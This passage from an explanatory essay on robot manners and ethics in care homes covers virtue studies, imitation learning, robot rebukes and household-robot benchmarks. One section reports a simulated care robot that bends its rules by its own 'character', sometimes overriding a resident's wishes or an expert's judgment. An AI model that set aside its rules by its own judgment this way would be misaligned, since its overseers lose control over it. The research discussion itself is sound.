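Vallor, in *Artificial Phronēsis as a Regulative Ideal in Robot Ethics*, is more pessimistic about building a wise robot, but more interested in what the attempt might be good for. She argues that practical wisdom combines several things, including moral perception, fitting emotion, imagination and careful deliberation, and she finds none of these in artificial agents. The closest example she knows of is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays with strategic skill but without any understanding of what the game means in the world. She compares the designer of a wise robot to someone who writes a basic legal aid program and specifies that it should have the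 wisdom of a Supreme Court justice.

Vallor nevertheless thinks the ideal can help designers criticise simpler methods and keep them from assuming that a simple method captures everything that matters. A care home could use her list when it reviews a bad visit. The staff might ask whether the robot detected both people in the room, whether its voice suited the mood, and whether it considered anything besides serving and leaving. These questions would reveal faults that a count of delivered cups would miss. The home would still need a lower standard for deciding when the robot was good enough to use.

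### Whether people see virtue in machines

Psychologists have studied whether people are willing to call a machine virtuous. In *Artificial virtue*, Gamez, Shank and colleagues (2020) wrote 15 short scenarios about an agent called JD, three for each of five areas of virtue: truth, justice, fear, wealth and honour. Some participants read that JD was a person and others that JD was an artificial intelligence. JD behaved either well or badly. At a car repair shop, for example, JD either reported only the repairs a car needed or invented faults. Participants then judged how virtuous or vicious JD was.

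They attributed both virtue and vice to the AI, but less of each than to a person who had done the same thing. Their explanations were also more varied and complex when JD was an AI.

*Can Mind Perception Explain Virtuous Character Judgments of Artificial Intelligence?* (Shank, North and colleagues, 2021) reports two further experiments by the same group, with 613 and 584 participants, that looked for the cause. Participants again made weaker judgments of character for AI. If half the participants in each experiment read about an AI, samples of this size would usually detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the gap need not be large. Part of the gap was statistically explained by how much of a mind people thought JD had. JD's perceived capacity to feel explained more of it than the perceived capacity to plan and act, which suggests that participants, like Aristotle,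 connected character with feeling.

*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) complicates this. It describes a randomised experiment that varied how capable of planning, and how capable of feeling, a machine seemed. People judged the machine more as they would judge a human when it seemed better able to plan and act, but not when it seemed better able to feel. This is stronger evidence about causes than the work of Shank and colleagues, who measured people's beliefs about JD's mind but did not vary them directly. However, the studies' questions differed somewhat, since the later one concerned how people judge machines morally and Shank and colleagues asked about character.

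People can also hold a machine responsible without thinking that it feels anything. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) found that participants thought ChatGPT was no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock, but rated a self-driving Tesla to be as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee.

None of this settles whether a machine can be virtuous. In some scenarios, the researchers assumed much of what is in dispute. In one, JD makes ample money as a musician and gives some to a music school damaged by a hurricane. An AI that owned money and gave it away would already be very unlike the tea robot. The researchers told participants what JD did, but participants could not find out why.

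Attributions can also be mistaken. The children in MIT's experiment could not tell whether a person was controlling the robot. If people's opinion decided the matter, the robot's virtue would depend on how well the operator hid. The village worthy's neighbours also mistake him for a good man, and Mencius did not think that their opinion made him one. In PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, a researcher named Zhang similarly warns that a chatbot study measured whether users attributed moral emotions to a chatbot and does not show that AI systems have them.

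Gamez and colleagues draw a more limited conclusion. On "relational" theories, whether something belongs to the moral community depends on how others relate to it, and people do seem to treat machines as having some character. Such a theory might count the tea robot as a member of the care home's moral community. Membership would not show that the robot was kind, because the carer who talks over the residents is a member too.

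### What behaviour could settle

Evidence about behaviour could help resolve much of this dispute. It bears most directly on whether a robot does the right thing, but also on its reasons, where those affect what it does. Researchers could take 100 scenes in which a resident is with a visitor and crying from sadness, and pair each with one in which she has tears in her eyes from laughing at his story. A robot that withdrew from 90 of the sad scenes and 85 of the happy ones would be responding mainly to tears, whereas one that withdrew from 90 of the sad scenes and only 5 of the happy ones would be responding to something much closer to distress. Researchers could test in a similar way whether the robot was considerate only when somebody was rating the visit. If it was, that would count against any claim that it chose the considerate act for its own sake.

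Behavioural tests could also show whether machines are stuck at the level of a nice teenager. A model and a group of experienced nurses could decide the same 200 cases, in which honesty conflicts with kindness or a promise with an urgent need. If the model agreed with the nurses about as often as they agreed with each other, on cases unlike its training data, it would be hard to maintain that it can't rank competing values. Okamoto's claim can be tested through behaviour too, since his virtual virtues have to work across many situations. Similar tests could show whether a robot's conduct stays stable over months and after software updates.

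No such test could show whether virtue requires feeling, because Aristotle and Driver disagree about what virtue is. They could watch the same thousand visits and neither would have to change their view. Observed behaviour also could not refute the claim that practical wisdom is by definition more than generalisation.

Behaviour alone also can't establish whether the robot feels anything as it backs out of the room. People would have little doubt about a nurse who behaved the same way, because her body and brain are like theirs and they reasonably assume that she feels roughly what they would. They can't assume this about a robot, particularly one trained to behave like her.

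## Whose conduct to copy, and whether human manners suit a robot

A care home can judge a robot by its conduct alone, without settling whether it feels anything, but the home still has to decide whose conduct the robot should copy. It could record one expert, all the staff, or a few people chosen for their character.

Recordings of a single expert, such as the teacher in Plymouth, are consistent but include her quirks. Recordings of many people cancel out individual quirks but keep common bad habits. Exemplars chosen for their character are rare.

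Whom the robot should copy depends on what it is learning. Some practices exist mainly to help people fit in with each other, and the majority can hardly be wrong about those. If nine in ten people in a building keep to the right of the corridor, the robot should too, even if Ruth, the admired nurse, keeps left. Talking over residents, by contrast, would be wrong however many of the staff did it. A home could therefore reasonably have the robot learn conventions from everyone and how to handle grief from Ruth. It would still need operators for anything that depends on the robot's body, such as how slowly a heavy machine should back out of a small bedroom.

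### Half a bow and half a handshake

Learning from many people can go wrong when they follow more than one custom. Suppose half the people in a care home greet a guest with a bow and half with a handshake, and everyone accepts either. Engineers record how far each person leans forward and how far they hold out their right hand.

| Greeting | Forward lean | Hand held out |
|---|---|---|
| Bow | 30° | 0 cm |
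| Handshake | 0° | 40 cm |
| Average of the two | 15° | 20 cm |

A robot that averaged a bow and a handshake would dip slightly and put its hand out halfway. Nobody in the home greets people like that, and the guest would not know whether to take the hand or bow back.

A common way of training a behavioural clone leads to exactly this gesture. The engineers adjust the model to make its squared error as small as possible, which means the average squared difference between its prediction and what people did. If the model predicts a lean of x degrees, its squared error is:

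½(x − 30)² + ½(x − 0)²

This comes to 450 for a bow (x = 30) and 450 for the upright posture of a handshake (x = 0), but only 225 for a halfway lean (x = 15). By this measure, the halfway lean is twice as good as either real greeting, even though nobody uses it. Recording more people doesn't help, because the extra data only confirm that the home is evenly split between the two greetings.

To keep the customs apart, the software can sort the recordings into bows and handshakes, learn a separate movement from each group, and then choose one greeting and carry it out in full. Diffusion models like Disney's can choose and complete one greeting without this sorting.

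The robot still has to choose between the greetings. If it chooses at random, it will hold out its hand to half of the guests who bow. If it waits for the guest to begin, and recognises the greeting nine times out of ten, it will get only one in ten wrong. Always using the more common greeting would be simpler, but in a home where 55% of people shake hands, it would greet the other 45% wrongly.

Averaging people's opinions causes similar trouble. Imagine another home, where half the residents rate shaking a guest's hand at +0.8 on Malle and colleagues' scale from −1 to +1. The other half avoid touching strangers for religious reasons and rate it at −0.6. The mean is +0.1, so the robot would treat the handshake as nearly neutral, which no resident does. It would do better to store two norms and record which residents hold each.

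Averaging people's conduct works badly even when they are all exemplars. Faced with a tearful resident and a visitor who might be bullying her, Ruth might withdraw, while the colleague who once ordered a bullying son out of the building might go in. A robot that averaged their responses would stop in the doorway and watch, following neither example.

### Who picks the models

If a care home chooses its exemplars by admiration, the choice depends on whose admiration counts. Suppose 30 of its 40 residents like a brisk, cheerful carer, but the other ten grew up somewhere more formal and find her presumptuous. If all 40 vote for one exemplar, the 30 will always outvote the ten. A manager could choose instead, but might favour the carers who cause managers the least trouble.

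Each resident could choose whose manner the robot copies in her own room, much as she might ask for a particular carer. This would settle most cases, since most of the delicate ones happen in bedrooms. Residents would then need a common standard only for shared spaces such as the lounge.

A company that sells one robot in 20 countries is less able to do this, because it has to train the robot before it has met any of the residents. It will be tempted to record whoever is nearby. Researchers have had the same difficulty, and recorded members of their own laboratory for the robot shopkeeper and worked mostly on university campuses for SCAND and its largest successor. People in their eighties hardly appear as models in any of this work, although their ideas of courtesy matter most in a care home.

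Studies of how people react to robots may have a similar bias. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023) systematically reviews diversity in human-robot interaction research. WEIRD is a term from psychology for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. If most participants are WEIRD, a finding that people accept a robot's manners may not hold elsewhere.

There is some evidence that people prefer local manners from robots too. Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues (2024), in *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios*, note that cross-cultural studies found a correlation between the kinds of politeness people prefer from robots and from each other. That supports training a robot on people from the place where it will work. In their own experiment, at a Swedish university, they found no significant differences between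 participants from Europe, Asia and Latin America. But with 17, six and one participants respectively, they could have detected only very large differences.

### Different manners for robots and remote users

All of this assumes that a robot should do what a suitable person would do in its place. This assumption may be wrong even if the home has chosen the right person. A carer can lay a hand on a weeping resident's shoulder, but the same touch from a machine might frighten her.

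People's expectations also depend on how the robot affects them. In one experiment, a robot on its way to a customer met a bystander at a lift and either gave way, pushed in or kept to the order of arrival. Bystanders responded mainly to whether it followed queuing norms, while customers relied more on being told what was happening. A robot trained only on customers' preferences might therefore annoy bystanders.

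Similar differences appear when people interact through a telepresence robot, typically a screen and camera on wheels. *Less Than Human* (Lin, Rhim and Moon, 2023) reports that different users of these robots expect different social norms. In another experiment, participants had two mock interviews with the same interviewer, one in person and one through a telepresence robot. They found the interviewer less polite, less likable and more awkward through the robot. An operator who speaks to a resident just as she would at the bedside may therefore seem colder than she means to, and may need to make her courtesy more obvious.

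Kaptelinin and colleagues tested whether a robot may answer rudeness with rudeness, as a person might. A hidden operator controlled a humanoid "waiter" that served refreshments to two customers. One customer was a researcher who followed a polite or a rude script, and the other was the participant, who mostly watched. When rude, the robot said things like "Hurry up" and told the customers to clean up after themselves. Each of the 24 participants saw all four combinations of polite and rude behaviour by the researcher and the robot, and rated each scene from 1 to 5.

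| Robot | Customer | How justifiable the robot's behaviour was | How comfortable the participant felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | Polite | 4.63 | 4.21 |
| Polite | Rude | 4.12 | 3.17 |
| Rude | Rude | 3.21 | 2.38 |
| Rude | Polite | 1.87 | 2.88 |

Participants thought the robot's rudeness was much more justifiable when the customer had been rude first, but they still preferred the robot to stay polite. They were least comfortable when both were rude, so a robot that is rude back may make everyone else at the table more uncomfortable.

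When the researchers asked about the issue in general, 17 of the 24 participants were wholly or partly against robots being rude to rude people. Their main reason was that a robot has no feelings to hurt and so should not act offended. A human waiter does have feelings, and a sharp reply from him shows the customer that they have been hurt. Some participants, though, found the polite robot too polite, and one wrote that it "feels weird if a robot ignores rude people and is too friendly".

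The participants were students aged 22 to 38 on a course in human-robot interaction, so they knew more about robots than most people. Their answers still suggest a workable rule for the tea robot, which is to ignore insults to itself rather than pretend to be hurt. The rule doesn't extend to wrongs against people such as the resident, who do have feelings.

### When a robot should rebuke someone

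Suppose the visitor asks the tea robot to bring him the resident's bank card from her drawer. A carer concerned only with manners might pretend not to have heard. Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020) argue in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* that a robot should sometimes tell a person plainly that their request is wrong, even though this is impolite.

One of their reasons is that a neutral answer can do harm. In earlier experiments, including those in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019), people read about or watched someone ordering a robot to destroy a computer in a room with two. The robot asked which one the person meant. Afterwards, participants were more inclined to think that the destruction was permissible and that the robot would consider it so. By the same logic, a tea robot that asked "Which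 drawer?" might make the theft seem more acceptable, even if it was never going to open the drawer.

Zhu and colleagues' other reason is the Confucian friend's duty to object to wrongdoing instead of merely pleasing people. They quote Confucius's remark that "a clever tongue and fine appearance are rarely signs of Goodness". They hope a rebuke will make the visitor imagine being robbed himself and feel shame, which Mencius regarded as the beginning of righteousness. The robot should speak when it hears the request, before any harm is done, and only if the rebuke is likely to help the visitor reflect.

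The appeal to shame may not suit every culture. According to *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships* (2023), much English-language philosophy and psychology presumes that shame is largely destructive, while Confucian philosophy and many East Asian communities associate it with moral development. A rebuke could therefore humiliate one visitor even if another would take it as a friend's concern.

Zhu and colleagues also cite research in which direct assertions were more persuasive to people who already thought an issue important, while polite language was more persuasive to those who did not. A visitor who sees nothing wrong with borrowing his aunt's card belongs to the second group, so a blunt rebuke may be less likely to persuade him. But persuading him is only one purpose of the rebuke. It also shows the resident, who hears it, that she has support.

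Zhu and colleagues accept that rank matters too. A son who rebukes his father may achieve nothing, and a thoughtful person may respond better to a hint. The robot would have to recognise such cases, and Zhu and colleagues leave open whether it could.

### How harsh a robot should be

In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) tested the idea that the severity of a robot's refusal should match how wrong the request is. They showed 58 people videos of a robot teaching two students to play Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot either asked whether the student was sure about making such a request or gave a rebuke such as "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"

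Participants judged whether the robot was too harsh, direct or polite, or not enough so. Their judgments depended on both the request and the reply, as one would expect if people want the two to match. The evidence that people like a robot best when its reply fits the offence is weaker. If they do, a rebuke should affect the robot's likeability differently for the two requests. The data slightly favoured a model without this difference, by a factor of about 1.5, which is too little to settle the question. The oldest participant was 61, so these ratings may not reflect what care-home residents would think.

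The wording matters as well as the severity. Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don't Ask Such Things*, showed 200 people online a robot working with two teammates, Sam and Riley. While Sam was out of the room, Riley asked the robot to do something wrong, ranging from tampering with the codes used for their pay to playing a harmless prank on Sam. The robot objected in one of four ways:

- bluntly
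- formally, with apologies and references to the rules
- in a familiar style, with endearments and appeals to the team
- so indirectly that the criticism was hard to make out

People use all four styles with each other, but the results supported a narrower range for robots, which Mott and colleagues call "bounded proportionality". The robot should be firmer about worse offences but always speak directly, in the first or second style. Participants found the indirect language uncanny or irritating, or thought it conflicted with other norms of working together. An earlier experiment with only 31 students at an engineering university had shown the same pattern.

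This is a problem for anyone who wants a robot to imitate a tactful nurse. Ruth might say, "Now, we don't go through people's drawers, do we, love?" She could say this without offending because of her voice, her age and her years in the building. A robot that copied her words could sound sinister, and a plain "I won't do that, because the card belongs to her" would probably work better. However, the experiment used only robots as the objecting speakers, so it doesn't show how much of the indirect language participants would also have disliked from a person.

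### Moral advice from a robot

A robot could also speak up before anyone has done anything wrong. Kim, Wen and colleagues, in *Robots as Moral Advisors*, tested this by giving people in the United States an easy chance to cheat. Participants threw a virtual die in private and were asked to report the first number they threw. Numbers from one to five earned 10 to 90 cents, with five earning the most, and a six earned nothing. Before the throw, a robot in a video gave participants one of three pieces of moral advice or no advice.

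Honest players would report a five about 17% of the time. The 199 people in the analysis reported fives far more often than that in all four groups. If a share c of a group claimed a five whatever they threw and the rest were honest, the share reporting a five would be c + (1 − c)/6. Solving for c gives an estimate of the share who cheated.

| The robot's advice | People | Reported a five | Estimated share of cheats |
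|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 35% | 22% |
| Cheating is morally wrong | 53 | 38% | 25% |
| A good community member would not cheat at others' expense | 47 | 43% | 31% |
| Cheating will make you a cheater | 48 | 48% | 38% |

None of the advice reduced the cheating. The groups that heard advice reported more fives than the group that heard none, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 27 percentage points or more. The robot had also told everyone, including the group without advice, that cheating would leave less money for the next participant, so the experiment tested whether moral advice adds anything to that warning.

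Kim and colleagues also measured participants' cultural outlook. Those who cared more about winning and outranking others claimed slightly larger bonuses, but the correlation was only 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. The researchers had expected the appeal to the community to work especially well on people who put the group first, but found no significant evidence that it did. These results offer little help to a designer who wants to fit the robot's advice to each person's culture.

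A follow-up with 663 participants compared a robot adviser with a human one and recorded the real throws, so the researchers knew who had cheated. When a person gave the advice about being a good community member, the odds of cheating were 62% lower than with no advice, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 86%. None of the robot's advice had a detectable effect. The researchers analysed the two kinds of adviser separately, so the results suggest but do not establish that people listen to a person more than to a robot.

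Robots may do better when they ask for generosity. Kim, Wen and colleagues (2023) had a robot encourage students to donate their earned lottery tickets to a charity event at their university. Advice that appealed to the students' roles drew more donations than advice that appealed to a rule. This does not by itself show that either kind of advice works better than saying nothing.

The finding that a robot's careless question can weaken a norm comes from what people said about an imagined order. The finding that a robot's moral advice fails to strengthen one comes from what people did when money was at stake, a much harder test, which may explain the difference. Together, the findings support a robot that refuses clearly more than one that lectures people about morals. When the visitor asks for the bank card, the tea robot should say no, give the reason in a sentence and call a member of staff,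 who has a better chance of changing his mind.

### Losing practice in courtesy

Even if the robot's manners suited everyone, the people around it might lose some of their own. Wong (2019), in *Rituals and Machines*, discusses what Vallor calls moral deskilling. Vallor holds that people acquire moral skills by practising them and seeing how others respond, so a robot that takes over situations where they would practise may leave them less skilled.

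A carer who makes 12 tea visits a day over 220 working days makes 2,640 visits a year. If one in 50 is difficult, she has about 53 chances a year to learn how to respond to a grieving resident. If the robot delivers the tea, she has none. If it calls her only for the difficult visits, she has to comfort residents she hasn't got to know on ordinary visits. The home would also lose the kind of carer it wanted its robot to copy, since Ruth presumably became good at this through thousands of such visits.

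Wong also mentions the suggestion that voice assistants make people, especially children, ruder because the assistants comply however people speak to them. He cites commentators rather than experiments, so this is best taken as a plausible guess.

Vallor's answer is to limit what robots do. They can take over work that exhausts carers, such as heavy lifting, and leave more time for conversation and comfort. Wong agrees but thinks her answer relies too much on individuals, who seldom control how their workplace uses technology. He looks instead to Confucian ritual, in which a community's shared practices give acts of care their meaning and train people to perform them. If the robot displaces those practices, carers lose a chance to practise, and the acts may also stop meaning anything to them. So the home should first decide which acts belong to people. It might let the robot wheel the trolley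 to the door, but have a carer knock, go in and hand over the cup.

A machine could also prompt people to be courteous. Wong describes a proposed mobile phone that "shouts back" at anyone who talks too loudly in public. In the care home, the robot might do this more gently by waiting until the carer in front of it had finished listening to a resident. The home would have to find out whether this taught her patience or merely irritated her.

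Wong admits that ritual may be too conservative to cope with fast technological change. He replies that communities update their rituals, and that a change too radical for ritual to handle would also be a problem for other moral standards, but he calls these answers "far from satisfactory". A more practical reply is that a remote operator still practises reading faces and choosing her words, although she gets no practice in touch or in sitting quietly with someone. She would also develop her tact in a control room, where new carers could not watch her.

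It is not yet known how much skill people would lose, but a care company could investigate. It could introduce the robot in a randomly chosen half of its homes. A year later, experienced nurses could watch the newest carers in every home make a few difficult visits without the robot. If the carers in the homes with the robot did worse, the company could give them back some of the tea rounds.

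## Whether copied behaviour holds up when situations change or norms conflict

A kind person stays kind in unfamiliar situations, so a fair test of copied kindness is a situation missing from the demonstrations. A robot trained to imitate people can drift into such situations through small mistakes, which then compound. It can also fail at its first step because it learned the wrong lesson from good examples.

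### Cues that only accompany the right act

Suppose a care home records 200 tea visits one summer. In 40 of them the resident is crying with a visitor, and the operator withdraws the robot. A box of tissues lies on the bed in 36 of those 40 visits and in four of the other 160. A robot that withdrew whenever it detected tissues and otherwise served the tea would match the operator's decision in 36 + 156 = 192 visits, or 96%.

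A behavioural clone may well come to rely on tissues, because they are easier to recognise in a picture than grief. In winter, when everyone has a cold and a box of tissues, the robot would then withdraw from every room without serving tea. If residents cry as often as before, it would agree with the operator on only 20% of visits.

Researchers call this causal confusion. The learner relies on something that accompanied the right act but was not the reason for it. More recordings from the same summer would not fix this, because the tissues would predict the operator's choice just as well in them too.

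The misleading cue can even be an effect of the action being copied. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone given pictures of the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded braking very well but drives badly, because on the road the light comes on only after it has braked. With the dashboard covered, the same model learns to brake for pedestrians. A tea robot could make this mistake if the operator always turned down its loudspeaker before apologising and withdrawing. The clone would learn to withdraw when the volume was low, but nobody would turn the volume down once it worked alone.

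A clone can therefore predict behaviour well and still have this problem. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game in which a clone predicted people's driving better when it also received the car's recent path. With that information, however, it drove only about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions.

Takeovers can themselves cause confusion, which Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) aimed to remove in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. They wanted to leave a large robot model unchanged and use an operator's takeovers to train a small add-on that corrects it. The add-on learns the difference between the operator's action and the robot's planned action. If the robot was about to roll forward at 30 cm a second and the operator slowed it to 10, the correction is −20 cm a second.

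If the add-on receives the intended speed as an input, the large model's knowledge goes unused, and a small network has to learn everything from a few takeovers. When the intended speed is 30 and the operator chooses 10, the add-on can subtract the 30 by itself, so it still has to learn the 10, which is the operator's whole action. Guo and colleagues prove that this is the same problem as ordinary behavioural cloning, however much data there is.

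To solve this, they withhold the intended action from the add-on, so that it has to relate the correction to the scene. Two hours of human data then raised the success rate for plugging a connector into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%. They still describe the broader class of such errors as "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

### Reasons that leave no trace

A robot may correctly treat the resident's tears and the visitor's presence as the cues for withdrawing without learning why the operator withdrew it. When the resident is crying alone the next day, the operator's reason still applies if she knew that this resident hates being seen crying, but not if she wanted to give two people privacy.

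Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that records of behaviour also don't show whether people have to do something or merely find it useful. Seeing someone do something doesn't show that it is allowed either, since the person may have broken a rule without anybody objecting.

This matters most when one norm has to give way to another. Arnold and Scheutz imagine a distracted pedestrian in the path of a truck. A robot that has inferred its goals from watching people has no incentive to push him clear, because people don't normally push each other. Similarly, a tea robot should take a cup out of a resident's hand if the cup contains cleaning fluid, even though it may never have recorded a carer doing this.

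### The spirit of a norm

Such a robot lacks a grasp of what Arnold and Scheutz call the spirit of a norm, meaning the purposes and priorities, often unstated, that determine how far the norm applies. Someone who waits for ever at a broken red light follows only the letter of the norm, as does someone who offers an old man a seat but does not get up. They also cite a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that stopped on the ramp at the edge of a crossing as the lights were changing, blocking a person in a wheelchair who was trying to cross.

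The tea robot's norm is to knock and wait for an answer, so that the resident can decide who comes in. If a carer knocks and hears only a thud and a groan, she goes in at once, because a resident who has fallen needs help more than privacy. In a shared room with curtains instead of doors, the same carer stops outside the curtain and asks. Because she knows what the norm is for, she can tell when to drop it and how to extend it to a place with nothing to knock on.

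A robot would learn little from people's complaints. Arnold and Scheutz observe that people seldom punish someone who follows only the letter of a norm. Instead, they roll their eyes or trust the person less, and a robot that relies on clear praise and blame to learn may miss both reactions.

Norms can also change which situations count as the same. When an ambulance crew carries a patient out through a library, an office or a bookshop, people there stop what they are doing to make way, although an electrician in the middle of a critical repair doesn't have to. A robot could watch each of these places for months without recording such an event.

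Arnold and Scheutz propose that a robot should learn norms in four steps:

1. Learn which situations count as the same kind of occasion, such as someone asking for directions.
2. Learn, in an explicit form, the norms that apply on that occasion.
3. Learn which of those norms to follow when they can't all be satisfied.
4. Choose the action that best achieves the robot's goal within those norms.

A robot built this way could report which norm it had followed, and people could correct that norm directly. In 2023, however, the authors considered only the last step solved. The proposal is therefore more useful as a list of what imitation leaves out than as a design.

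### A care robot that may bend its rules

In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) describe a simulated care robot that can break a rule for a resident's good, which they call pro-social rule bending. In one scenario, the robot reminds an elderly resident to take her medicine, and she postpones the reminder, then acknowledges it without taking the medicine. The robot can remind her again, record the missed dose for later review, or alert a care worker at once. One rule requires it to obey the resident, while another requires it to report anyone who acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine. Reporting her may protect her health but overrides her choice.

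The software checks each option against the rules and estimates how it would affect the resident's wellbeing and autonomy. Obeying her scores 1 for autonomy, recording the dose scores 0.5 and alerting the care worker scores −0.7. The software then looks up the three most similar cases in a set of judgments made by a practitioner with over ten years' experience in elder care. Each judgment records whether the action was acceptable and whether the practitioner was considering wellbeing or autonomy, so it includes a little of the practitioner's reasoning.

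The last component is the robot's "character", a set of numbers for how strongly it favours autonomy and wellbeing, and how much risk it accepts. The robot departs from a rule only if the expert cases support doing so and the result fits its character.

The robot's character can also stop it from doing what a rule recommends. Suppose the expert cases count against an alert because of the resident's autonomy, and the alert's autonomy score is −0.7. The robot rejects the alert if this score is below (C − 10)/10, where C is the robot's preference for autonomy. If C is 8, the limit is −0.2, so the robot rejects the alert. If C is 2, the limit is −0.8, so the robot may send the alert unless the risk is too high.

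Ramanayake and Nallur ran six cases with robots of four different characters. The medicine was a painkiller, a blood-pressure drug or insulin, and the resident had previously missed either no doses or two. All four robots alerted the care worker at the first opportunity in both insulin cases, and also when the resident had already missed two doses of the blood-pressure drug. Their characters made a difference only in the other three cases. When the resident refused a painkiller for the first time, a cautious robot that favoured autonomy kept reminding her, while a bolder one eventually only recorded the missed dose. The robot that favoured wellbeing alerted the care worker after the resident had twice said she would take the painkiller and hadn't.

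Two ethicists rated each robot's behaviour from 1 to 5, considering its character, its rules and the expert opinions. Their 48 ratings averaged 4.1. The average was 4.5 for the three cases in which all the robots behaved alike, but 3.7 for the three that tested rule bending, in which the robots behaved differently. The lowest rating, a 2, went to a fairly balanced robot that kept asking the resident to take a painkiller after two missed doses.

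The ethicist who gave that 2 also gave two robots only a 3 for alerting the care worker about the blood-pressure drug, arguing that robots with such a strong preference for autonomy should have overruled the expert. Scoring this way rewards a robot for acting in character, but a resident who needed the drug might have preferred a less consistent one.

Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that each trait is a single number that applies everywhere, so a home can't make the robot strict about one medicine and lenient about a more important one. They deliberately simplified the simulation and do not intend it for real use. All four robots could bend the rules, so the results don't show how much better they were than a robot that simply followed the rules. The software also received the facts of each case as numbers, whereas a tea robot has to recognise from a picture that something is wrong.

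### Tests on new and conflicting cases

Robot models that turn pictures and instructions directly into movements often fail to detect when something is wrong. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) compared how such models moved when the premise of an instruction was true and when it was false, and found that all of them tended to persist with the usual movement. Even in runs that failed because of the conflict, the early part of the movement was similar to that of a normal successful run, with an average similarity above 0.65 for every model. A tea robot with this fault might start putting down the cup even though someone had moved the table.

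Vision-language models, which choose an action in words, have a better chance of detecting when a situation has changed or norms conflict. *EgoNormia* (2025) tested them on first-person videos of everyday situations and found them worse than people, mainly because they misjudged which norms were relevant and which took priority. But in *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people check the answers that EgoNormia counted as correct, and the checkers often disagreed with them. Some answers put tidying up ahead of dealing with an immediate danger.

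Li and colleagues therefore asked models to suggest their own actions and to give visible facts and reasons for each. They scored the results against annotations that people had made or checked. The overall score is the geometric mean of three scores, which measure how well the actions, the facts and the links between them match the annotations. The best of the 12 models, GPT-5.2, scored 0.385 out of 1. In one clip, someone holds out a shuttlecock to a nearby badminton player. One model recognised the game but not what was happening between the two people, and suggested serving the shuttlecock over the net.

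Human scores were low too. Three people each chose an action for 30 of the clips, and their choices scored an average of 0.257 for agreement with the annotations. The models scored between 0.28 and 0.39 on a similar measure over all the clips. Li and colleagues warn against concluding that the models did better than people, because the comparison was not controlled. A likelier explanation for the low human scores is that several actions are reasonable in most scenes and people don't all choose the same one.

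The test closest to the tea round is in *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, November 2026), which had models control a simulated household robot through 750 scored episodes. In one, a small child mistakes a cup of wine for juice, and the robot has to refuse to give it to her and also move it out of her reach. In another, a man has asked the robot to keep a wedding slideshow secret from his fiancée, who then asks about it. The robot fails if it reveals the slideshow, hints at it or lies.

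| Model | Ordinary household life | Several people's interests | Safety | A family's own customs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86% | 77% | 78% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 84% | 71% | 79% | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77% | 62% | 83% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 13% | 22% | 37% |

GPT-4o, the best model in the GRACE study of household robots two years earlier, did badly partly because it often wrote a reply without using the command that makes the robot speak. The newer models passed most episodes, but all of them did worst when several people wanted different things. They were also much better at remembering what a person had told them (87% on average) than at inferring what someone else knew or believed (66%). A tea robot with this weakness might remember that the resident's sister had died and mention it to a visitor who hadn't heard.

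The episodes about customs follow a family celebrating the Korean New Year. To test whether the models were relying on what they already knew, Kim and colleagues reversed some of the stated norms, for example by having children served before elders. Of the 57 passes under the original norms, 56 remained passes under the reversed ones. The models were impressively flexible in following stated norms, but they may still not recognise when to abandon one, for example when a guest chokes while food is being served.

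The results compare models with each other, not with people. Kim and colleagues also wrote each episode to have one appropriate outcome, so the scores don't cover dilemmas on which considerate people disagree. *GRACE* had already found that such disagreement is common. *InterSocialBench* (2026) cites further work by Wachowiak and colleagues, in which how closely language models' answers matched people's varied with the task.

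Specialising a model for robots may not improve its social judgment. *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models* (Weiner and Korpan, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Robotics-ER on records of real conversations between people and robots. The model was better than GPT-4o-mini at detecting a robot's errors and competence but worse at detailed social judgments. The two models come from different families, so specialisation may not be the cause of these differences.

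Kim and colleagues provide some direct evidence about imitation. They trained a small model partly on recordings of how another model had handled similar episodes. Its overall pass rate rose from 27% to 53%, mostly because it became better at carrying out its decisions. Its judgement improved much less. In the safety episodes, its pass rate rose from 30% to 47%, but the share in which it reasoned towards a suitable response went from 60% to 55%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

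### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

A well-mannered robot may also lose people's trust if it shows poor judgment. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied how people react when a humanoid robot breaks the norms of conversation. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men talked with the robot, Pepper, which an operator secretly controlled from a script. Pepper made eye contact, gestured and nodded while talking with half of the men, and spoke the same words to the others without moving.

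The men chatted with Pepper, chose the most useful item for surviving on a desert island and ranked five paintings, while Pepper tried to change their minds. It behaved well in the first two sessions. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons for its advice.

Trust fell in both groups, and Pepper's influence over the men's decisions dropped by more than half. When the expressive Pepper made mistakes, a sensor on the forehead recorded more activity in brain regions that people use to reason about other minds. Levels of oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding, also rose. Men with higher levels during these errors trusted the robot less, which Topoglu and colleagues interpret as a sign of wariness.

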